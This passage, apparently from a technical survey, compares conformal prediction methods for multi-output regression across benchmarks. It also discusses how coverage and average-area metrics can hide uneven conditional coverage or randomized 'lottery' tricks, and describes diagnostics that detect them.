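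Coverage in that worst case was 90.2 percent, so it did not reveal the bad settings. The sweeps on House and Blog were at the 90 percent level, where the default works well, so they do not show whether the same rules suit 99 percent regions. For those regions, the density region's lead on Blog suggests that a larger γ might work better.

### Shapes chosen to be difficult

English and Lippert used simulation to test shapes that no ellipse can fit. Their four toy distributions are a checkerboard, two interlocking moons, concentric circles and a spiral. JAPAN, their density-threshold method, can draw regions with holes or separate pieces. They compared it with 11 other methods at 90 percent on 25 random splits. Average areas for five of the 12 were:

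| Method | Region | Checkerboard | Moons | Circles | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAPAN | density above a threshold | 27.95 | 2.06 | 14.76 | 11.65 |
| PCP | balls around simulated outcomes | 32.62 | 2.47 | 18.43 | 14.28 |
| CONTRA | image of a ball in noise space | 44.04 | 3.54 | 34.06 | 25.21 |
| RCP | ellipse | 57.80 | 4.84 | 35.73 | 26.38 |
| JANET | rectangle | 57.59 | 4.57 | 35.57 | 31.57 |

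Coverage was between 88 and 92 percent for all 12 methods. JAPAN's regions have less than half the area of the ellipses on every shape, a difference too large to be explained by two points of coverage. PCP comes second each time, with areas 17 to 25 percent larger than JAPAN's. It draws possible outcomes from a model and puts a ball of the same size around each one, so its region can have gaps, but the balls extend past the edges of thin shapes. CONTRA's region is a stretched ball that has to stay in one piece, so it covers the empty space between the rings.

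These results show that JAPAN can follow a complicated shape when the data have one. The toy distributions are known, but the published table does not include oracle areas, so readers cannot tell whether JAPAN's regions are close to the smallest possible size or only closer to it than the other methods' regions.

The toy shapes are also a weak test of methods at 99 percent confidence, because a distribution without tails can't show how a method handles them. If outcomes are spread evenly over a shape with sharp edges, like the squares of a checkerboard, the smallest 99 percent region is only 10 percent larger than the smallest 90 percent region. On Blog, the measured regions grew seven- to ninefold from 90 to 99 percent.

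English and Lippert also tested the methods on four tabular datasets and four sets of time series. Some of these also come from simulators, but nobody designed them to have rings or gaps. Average volumes at the 90 percent level were:

| Dataset | JAPAN | CONTRA | PCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16.3 | 18.8 | 16.6 |
| River flow, two outputs | 5.06 | 5.33 | 7.39 |
| River flow, four outputs | 24.1 | 59.3 | 111.6 |
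| Supply chain (scaled) | 61.3 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| COVID-19 | 401 | 564 | 611 |
| Particle | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| Drone | 1.47 | 1.51 | 3.21 |
| Pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.60 |

JAPAN has the smallest average on all eight datasets, but its lead over the runner-up is usually much smaller than the 14 to 20 percent it had on the toy shapes. The lead is 1 to 5 percent on six datasets, 9 percent on Pedestrian and 59 percent on the river flow data with four outputs. On COVID-19, the runner-up is NLE, an elliptical method, with an average of 416. On Energy and the supply chain data, the lead is smaller than the standard error of JAPAN's own average. On the particle data, the 1 percent lead understates JAPAN's advantage, because JAPAN covered 91 percent of outcomes while CONTRA covered only 87 percent.

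PCP beats CONTRA on all four toy shapes but loses to it on seven of the eight other datasets. Methods that leave gaps in their regions do better on the toy shapes. When the outcomes have no gaps, PCP's separate balls fill a connected area only roughly, and CONTRA's single smooth piece does better. Rankings on toy shapes therefore depend heavily on which shapes the author picked.

Coverage also varied much more on the time series than on the toy shapes. On the drone data, CFRNN covered 99 percent of outcomes at a nominal 90 percent, and its regions were 3.8 times as large as JAPAN's. CFRNN divides the allowed miss rate among the time steps, as if misses at different steps never happened together. A forecast that is wrong at one step is often wrong at the next, so the method covers more outcomes than intended.

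### Thirteen datasets and nine methods

The broadest of these comparisons is *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, which tests nine methods, including two that it proposes. Its 13 datasets have 7,207 to 50,000 cases and 2 to 16 outputs, with 2,048 cases of each dataset set aside for calibration. It repeats the comparison with three kinds of prediction model.

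DR-CP, which applies one density threshold to all cases, had the smallest mean area, but C-HDR, which draws a separate highest-density region for each case, generally had a smaller median area. This held for all three prediction models.

The example with 2 percent volatile storms shows how this happens. Suppose both methods know the true distribution and have the same marginal coverage.

| Level | Method | Area, calm storm | Area, volatile storm | Mean area | Median area |
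|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Common threshold | 15.7 | 0 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| 90% | Separate regions | 14.5 | 231.5 | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| 99% | Common threshold | 30.6 | 210.6 | 34.2 | 30.6 |
| 99% | Separate regions | 28.9 | 463.0 | 37.6 | 28.9 |

The common threshold shrinks the regions for volatile storms, which lowers the mean area, and slightly enlarges those for calm storms, which raises the median area. The reduction in mean area falls from 18 percent at the 90 percent level to 9 percent at the 99 percent level, where there are too few calm storms to make up for leaving out all the volatile ones.

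Rectangular regions were larger than those of the best density methods. PCP tended to have the largest median region size, which agrees with its poor results on English and Lippert's benchmarks. L-CP, which like CONTRA sets its region in noise space, produced regions only slightly larger than C-HDR's, and the difference was not significant. In one of the study's simulations, where the outcomes form two separate groups, L-CP drew a single connected region across both, but this weakness had little effect on its results on the 13 datasets.

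Computing time may decide the choice between methods with similar areas. Methods that draw samples for every case typically took 100 to 200 times as long as those that do not. C-HDR draws samples to set its threshold, while DR-CP and L-CP need none. The study also tested the methods on small colour images of 3,072 numbers each and reached similar conclusions about region size and computing time.

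### How far the results carry over

The best-supported result is that a common density threshold gives the smallest mean area. This rule ranked first on English and Lippert's four toy shapes and on eight other datasets. JAPAN uses the same rule as DR-CP, with a normalizing flow as its density model. The comparative study is the stronger evidence, since DR-CP is not one of the methods it proposes. Theory also predicts the result, which applies only to the mean area and depends on a density estimate good enough to rank the points correctly.

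Meyer and Xu's kernel region was smaller than the ellipse in the simulation and on all three real datasets at every level they tested. Its advantage in area ranged from 9 to 93 percent, and none of the other studies tested it. The finding that the ellipse compares less favorably at 99 percent confidence than at 90 is less general, since the opposite happened on Bio and Blog with two outputs.

The number of datasets overstates the amount of independent evidence. The comparative study's 13 datasets come from nine distinct sources, because two are river flow datasets, three are successive panels of one medical survey, and two concern the same supply chain problem. Meyer and Xu's experiments also use three of the 13, House, Bio and Blog, and English and Lippert also use the river and supply chain data. A peculiarity of one popular dataset can therefore affect the conclusions of several papers.

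Of these three studies, only Meyer and Xu's compares areas at both 90 and 99 percent. English and Lippert report areas at 90 percent, and their calibration curves stop at 95 percent. The comparative study draws its example regions at levels up to 80 percent, and its rankings are not broken down by level.

Some of the methods would need changes before anyone could test them at 99 percent. C-HDR, for example, scores an outcome by the share of simulated outcomes whose density is at least as high. The comparative study used 100 simulated outcomes per case, so even with a perfect model, the real outcome has a lower density than all 100 in one of every 101 cases on average, and then gets the highest possible score, 1.

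With 100 simulated outcomes per case, about 20 of 2,048 calibration cases would get the highest score, 1, on average. The 99 percent threshold is the 2,029th smallest score, so it equals 1 whenever at least 20 cases get that score. This would happen in more than half of all calibration sets, and the prediction region would then be the whole plane. With 1,000 simulated outcomes per case, only about two calibration cases would score 1 and the problem would practically disappear, but the simulation would take ten times as long. At 90 percent, 100 outcomes per case are enough, so testing only at that level would never expose the fault.

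## Faults that good coverage and small average area can hide

Coverage and average area both describe a whole set of test cases, so a method can do well on both and still serve some users badly, for example by missing mostly on the storms that are hardest to forecast. It can also lower its average area by giving a few randomly chosen storms no region at all.

### Misses concentrated in the hard cases

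Suppose half of all storms are easy to forecast and half are hard. Errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 in each direction for easy storms and 3 for hard ones, and every circle has the right centre. To cover 90 percent of storms overall, a forecaster can use circles of the same size for every storm, a separate 90 percent circle for each kind, or, like DR-CP, one density threshold for all storms.

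| Method | Area, easy storm | Area, hard storm | Average area | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same circle for all | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Separate circles | 14.5 | 130.2 | 72.3 | 90% | 90% |
| Common density threshold | 24.6 | 97.0 | 60.8 | 98% | 82% |

At matched coverage, the common threshold has the smallest average area, but it misses 18 percent of the hard storms. With a threshold t, a circle misses with probability 2πσ²t, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This probability is nine times as large for hard storms, so the miss rates must be 18 percent for hard storms and 2 percent for the others to average 10 percent.

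As with the volatile storms earlier, the threshold saves area by shifting coverage to the storms where extra coverage adds the least area. Starting from the separate circles, one more percentage point of coverage adds 0.63 units of area for an easy storm and 5.7 for a hard one. Lowering coverage by a point on the hard storms and raising it by a point on the easy ones therefore reduces the average area, and further shifts keep reducing it until one more point adds 3.1 units for both.

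At 99 percent confidence, the separate circles have an average area of 144.7, and the common threshold gives 133.1. The threshold misses 0.2 percent of easy storms and 1.8 percent of hard ones, so it still misses hard storms nine times as often. It reduces the average area by 11.6 units at both confidence levels, which is a 16 percent reduction at 90 percent confidence but only 8 percent at 99.

The imbalance is also much harder to notice at 99 percent. With 80 percent power, as before, an evaluator who knows which storms are hard needs about 130 of them to detect 82 percent coverage instead of the promised 90, and about 1,470 to detect 98.2 percent instead of the promised 99.

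Whether the threshold's behaviour is a fault depends on the user. A rescue service that divides a fixed budget over a whole season may be happy to search less where searching is expensive. But a resident in the path of a hard storm was promised 90 percent coverage and got 82. The area-rank score is consistent with the resident's view, ranking the separate circles first at 103.8, the common threshold second at 112.3 and the shared circle last at 147.6. Evaluators who report only coverage and average area would rank the threshold first.

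*Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets* (Ohn, 2026) measures the same effect in simulations where the true density is known. Each case had three input features and two or five outputs, and the nominal level was 90 percent. In the first model, the errors were normal with a spread that depended on the inputs. In the second, the outcomes came from four clusters of very different widths. In the third, some outcomes lay close to a thin ring. The table gives the volume of the common-threshold regions relative to the oracle regions, which have 90 percent coverage for every input. Coverage error is the average gap, in percentage points, between coverage at a given input and 90 percent.

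| Model | Outputs | Volume, common threshold | Coverage error, common threshold | Coverage error, separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.938 | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.781 | 5.33 | 0.68 |
| Clusters | 2 | 0.813 | 4.79 | 0.77 |
| Clusters | 5 | 0.636 | 4.86 | 0.97 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.969 | 2.10 | 0.78 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.905 | 3.38 | 1.00 |

The separate regions stayed within 2 percent of the oracle volume, and their small coverage errors come from calibration and simulation noise. In the cluster model with two outputs, the common threshold gave 19 percent less volume than the oracle. Overall coverage was 89.6 percent for the common threshold and 89.9 percent for the separate regions, a gap far too small to explain the difference in volume. Both methods used the true density, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

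C-HDR, a score from the comparison on 13 datasets, fixes this problem. It scores an outcome by the share of the forecast distribution that lies where the density is higher than at the outcome, so a value of 0.9 means the same thing for every storm.

If the forecast density is wrong, coverage can still vary between cases. Ohn therefore adds a second stage that uses held-out data to estimate how often candidate regions contain the outcome for inputs near the new case. With a poor density estimate in the five-output cluster model, this reduced the coverage error from 7.06 to 2.77 points. With a good estimate in the two-output normal model, it raised the error from 1.62 to 2.38 points, because the second stage adds noise and leaves less data for the density model. Overall coverage was close to 90 percent in both models, with and without the second stage, so it did not reveal these differences.

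Forecasters who have only point predictions can use a simpler correction. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, train a model to predict the covariance of the errors for each case, then measure each error in units of that spread. The resulting regions are ellipses that grow, shrink and tilt with the inputs. In the example with easy and hard storms, this gives the separate circles. The correction is exact if the errors have an elliptical distribution and the predicted covariance is right. Otherwise the shape of the errors, and so the coverage, can still depend on the inputs.

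### What conditional coverage can and cannot guarantee

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, use a definition that covers everything from marginal to fully conditional coverage. Let Z be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let f be a function of the inputs X. The condition is that

average of f(X) × (Z − (1 − α)) = 0.

Coverage can be tested with a weight f that depends on the forecast's inputs. The condition is that f times the coverage error averages to zero, where the coverage error is 1 if the region contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, minus the target of 0.90 or 0.99. If f is always 1, this condition is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for hard storms and 0 for the rest, it is coverage for hard storms. Requiring the condition for every bounded f gives exact conditional coverage.

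The same formula measures how far a method's conditional coverage is from the nominal level. If f is +1 where conditional coverage is above nominal and −1 where it is below, the average is the mean absolute gap between the two, which is the largest value any f between −1 and 1 can produce. At 90 percent, the gap is 8 points for the common density threshold, which is off by 8 points in both halves, and 10 points for the shared circle.

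Coverage is easy to guarantee in a few groups chosen beforehand. If the forecaster calibrates separately within each group, the usual conformal guarantee holds in every one. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this Mondrian conformal prediction. But each group needs its own calibration cases. At 99 percent confidence, avoiding infinite regions takes at least 99 cases per group, or 990 for ten groups.

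Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage unless its regions are useless. If the inputs are continuous, no past storm had exactly the same inputs as the new one, so the data cannot rule out that storms with these inputs behave differently from all others. A method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for every input and every possible distribution has to allow for that possibility. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such a method essentially cannot improve on the useless forecaster from earlier, who declares the whole plane with probability 90 percent and the empty set otherwise.

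A weaker guarantee is 90 percent coverage in every group that holds at least, say, a tenth of all cases, without naming the groups in advance. A 99 percent region meets this guarantee automatically, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 10 percent. For bivariate normal errors, a 99 percent region has twice the area of a 90 percent region. Guaranteeing 99 percent coverage in every such group takes a 99.9 percent region, which needs at least 999 calibration cases.

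There is little room to improve on this solution, although it looks crude. A theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that, if the inputs are continuous, any interval method that keeps the 90 percent guarantee for all distributions produces intervals that are on average at least 0.9 times as long as the shortest ones with 99 percent coverage. Methods that do better in practice rely on assumptions, for example that the spread of the errors changes smoothly with the inputs. Evaluators therefore have to test conditional coverage, because no general guarantee can replace the test.

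### Testing for uneven coverage

The simplest test is to count hits by group. It works well if the evaluator can guess which groups matter, such as fast storms or particular seasons. For cases where the relevant groups are unknown, researchers have used several automatic diagnostics.

The coverage gap sorts the test cases into clusters of similar inputs and averages the absolute difference between each cluster's coverage and the nominal level. Worst-slab coverage searches more widely:

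1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs, which amounts to choosing random weighted sums of the features.
2. For each direction, consider every slab, meaning all test cases whose weighted sum lies between two limits.
3. Ignore slabs that contain less than a chosen share of the cases, such as a tenth.
4. Report the lowest coverage found in any remaining slab.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, tested these diagnostics on simulated data with eight input features, of which only the first affected the spread of the outcome. They used 1,500 test cases and two kinds of nominal 90 percent intervals, one with the same width for every case and the other an oracle interval with exactly 90 percent coverage for every input.

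| Diagnostic | Same width for all | Oracle intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap between clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Classifier-based gap | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| True average gap | 9.8 points | 0 |

The clusters hide the fault because they depend on all eight features, so most of them mix cases with narrow and wide error distributions. Worst-slab coverage can instead show a fault where none exists. It is 79 percent for perfect intervals because it is the lowest of a very large number of noisy averages. Coverage in a slab of 150 cases has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so with enough slabs, some will fall far below 90 percent by chance. In a larger run by Braun and colleagues, the oracle intervals still seemed to fail with 50,000 test cases.

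A worst-slab figure therefore needs a baseline. An evaluator can replace the real hits and misses with random ones, rerun the search on the same inputs, and see how low the worst slab's coverage falls when every case has a 90 percent chance of a hit. Alternatively, the evaluator can find the slab on half of the test cases and measure its coverage on the other half.

The classifier-based diagnostic, which Braun and colleagues propose, turns the question into a prediction task. If coverage is 90 percent for every input, the inputs carry no information about which cases will be misses, and no classifier can beat the constant guess of 90 percent. The steps for their recommended version are:

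1. Record a hit or a miss for each test case.
2. Train a classifier on four-fifths of the cases to predict the probability of a hit from the inputs.
3. For each remaining case, take hit minus 0.9 if the classifier predicts a probability above 90 percent, and 0.9 minus hit if it predicts one below, where a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0.
4. Repeat until every case has had its turn, and average the results.

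On average, this number cannot exceed the true gap, because a classifier that puts a case on the wrong side of 90 percent lowers it. A high value is therefore rarely a false alarm, but a low value may only mean that the classifier was weak. On eight real datasets, the clustering approach recovered about 34 percent of the largest gap that any classifier found, compared with 69 percent for LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default.

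All these comparisons were at the 90 percent level. With 1,500 test storms, half of them hard, the common density threshold has a gap of 8 points at 90 percent and 0.8 points at 99. The standard errors would be about 0.75 and 0.26 points, so both gaps are detectable in principle. But at 99 percent the classifier would have only about 15 misses to learn from, so if it found no pattern in which storms are hard, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

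Two other diagnostics group the cases by region size and by outcome. The first, size-stratified coverage, showed no fault in the constant-width intervals because they all fell in one group. The second raised a false alarm even for the oracle intervals. A good 90 percent interval leaves out extreme outcomes, so their coverage is low however good the forecast is.

In a benchmark on 12 real datasets, Braun and colleagues found that methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest conditional coverage gaps, and that better conditional coverage often came with larger regions. A table that leaves out conditional coverage will therefore tend to make these methods look worse.

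### Shorter intervals by lottery

Average area can also improve without better forecasts. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two doctors. Past data show that 60 percent of patients recover within four years and 80 percent within five. Asked for 60 percent intervals, Alice always answers "0 to 4 years". Bob answers "0 to 5 years" with probability 0.75 and "0 to 0 years" otherwise. Bob's intervals cover 0.75 × 80 = 60 percent of patients, the same as Alice's, and average 3.75 years long instead of 4, even though he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover immediately.

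Min and colleagues call the general recipe the "prejudicial trick". It works on top of any conformal method:

1. Choose a probability p between 1 − α and 1.
2. For each new case, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is above p, return an empty set or a single point.
4. Otherwise, return the method's region at the higher level (1 − α)/p.

If a method gives a fraction p of cases regions with coverage (1 − α)/p and gives the rest empty regions, its overall coverage is p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α, as required. At 90 percent confidence with p = 0.95, one case in 20 gets an empty region and the others get regions at the 94.7 percent level.

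The trick lowers the average area if area divided by coverage is smaller at the higher level than at the original one. For bivariate normal errors around the right centre, this ratio is never smaller at the higher level. With p = 0.95, the informed forecaster's average area at 90 percent would rise from 14.5 to 17.6. At 99 percent with p = 0.995, it would rise from 28.9 to 33.1. Min and colleagues similarly prove that the trick makes intervals longer for every α and p when conformal scores are normally distributed.

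More generally, the trick cannot improve regions that are already as small as possible. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the shortest possible average length is a convex function of the miss rate. Since this length is zero at zero coverage, length divided by coverage never falls as coverage rises. A gain from the trick is therefore a sign that the original regions were larger than necessary.

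The experiments of Min and colleagues created such waste on purpose. They added a constant bias of 5, 10 or 20 to the outcomes in ten regression datasets, to imitate a misspecified model, and compared ordinary conformal intervals with and without the trick at 90 percent. Four of the results were:

| Dataset | Added bias | Ordinary length | Length with the trick | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 10.14 | 9.63 | −5.0% |
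| Bike | 10 | 20.46 | 19.59 | −4.3% |
| Blog | 20 | 41.67 | 41.13 | −1.3% |
| Facebook-2 | 10 | 20.97 | 21.01 | +0.2% |

The trick gave shorter intervals on nine of the ten datasets, with almost unchanged coverage, though the difference on Facebook-1 was only 0.01 against a reported spread of 0.18, too small to count. In all ten, the ordinary interval was only slightly longer than twice the bias. It was centred on the forecast and had to reach past the shifted outcomes, so most of it was empty. Going from 90 to 95 percent then adds little length, which is why the trick works. Moving the centre by the amount of the bias would have shortened the intervals far more.

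The trick always reduces the average area by less than α, which is 10 percent at the 90 percent level and 1 percent at the 99 percent level. A share p of the cases gets regions at the higher level, which are at least as large as the original ones, so the average area is at least p times the original average. The saving is therefore less than α, because p is larger than 1 − α. A saving of a few percent at the 90 percent level still matters, because published gains of that size are common.

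This limit applies only if the unlucky cases get no region. Min and colleagues also describe a version that mixes regions at two levels, which can reduce the average area further. In the earlier example, where 3 percent of errors scatter around a point ten units to the east, a 99 percent circle around the forecast has area 345. Suppose a quarter of the storms, chosen at random, get the 96.9 percent circle, with area 43, and the others get the 99.7 percent circle, with area 403. Overall coverage is still 99 percent, but the average area falls by 9 percent, to 313. The original region was again a poor one, since the highest-density region has an area of only 44.

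### Catching the lottery

Tests of conditional coverage do not detect the trick of returning an empty region at random. The random draw ignores the inputs, so if the original method covers 90 percent of hard storms, so does the version with the trick. Min and colleagues therefore propose a separate check, interval stability. The evaluator runs the method many times on the same case with the same calibration data, computes the variance of the region's size, and averages over cases. Ordinary conformal intervals score zero. With the trick, the score is p(1 − p) times the average squared size of the regions that are not empty, where p is the probability of returning an empty region.

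In the experiments, the trick scored between 0.58 and 1.26. Localized conformal prediction, which scales each interval by an estimate of the local error size, scored between 0.01 and 1.41 with that estimate retrained for every run. A score above zero is therefore not proof of a trick, because training a neural network also involves chance. But reporting only the best of several training runs would exploit that chance, much as the trick does.

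These scores cannot be on the same scale as the lengths in the table above. The trick cut the length by 4.3 percent on Bike, so at least 4.3 percent of cases must have received a single point instead of an interval. With intervals about 20 long, the variance in length would be at least 17, but the reported score is 0.58. We can tell from the scores that a method is random, but not how much of the reported gain comes from the randomness.

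A score of zero also proves less than it seems to. A method could choose its unlucky storms by the last digit of the recorded air pressure. The same storm would then always get the same region, and the variance would be zero. Three simpler checks would still work:

- The median area goes up when the mean goes down. Bob's median interval is 5 years long and Alice's is 4.
- Coverage among the smallest regions is far below the nominal level, because empty regions never contain the outcome. Size-stratified coverage, which was no use for intervals of constant width, finds this at once.
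- Proper scores get worse. On Bike, an "interval" consisting of one point misses by about 10, which costs about 200 points at the 90 percent level, while an ordinary interval scores a little over 20.

The third check works for nested regions in general. Their average area-rank score is lowest at the area that gives 90 percent coverage, so randomly mixing smaller and larger areas cannot improve it.

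### Infinite or empty

A predictor can reach exact coverage without randomness or a forecast. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) includes a "trivial predictor" for forecasts made one after another. At the 90 percent level, it repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one empty one. At 99 percent, one interval in a hundred is empty. Coverage is exactly 90 or 99 percent at the end of every cycle, whatever the data.

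The predictor is deterministic, so a stability check finds no variation between runs. Christoffersen's independence test does reject its 90 percent regions. Over 1,000 pairs of successive days, the miss rate is 11.1 percent after a hit and zero after a miss, which gives a statistic of 22.3, far above the critical value. For the 99 percent regions, the same pattern gives a statistic of 0.2, so the predictor passes.

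A serious method can start to behave like this predictor. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the daily opening prices of American Express shares at the 95 percent level. One of them, DtACI, adjusts its working miss rate after every hit or miss. If the rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite.

| Method | Coverage | Median length | Average length | 90th percentile of length |
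|---|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 95.6% | 12.6 | infinite | infinite |
| SF-OGD | 94.8% | 13.8 | 16.4 | 32.3 |
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 11.5 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

Liu and colleagues, who propose UP-OCP, tuned the settings of a rival method, SF-OGD, on the test data. Another method, DtACI, gave an infinite interval on at least one day in ten, so its interval was certain to contain the outcome on those days. DtACI still looks better than SF-OGD when judged by coverage and median length.
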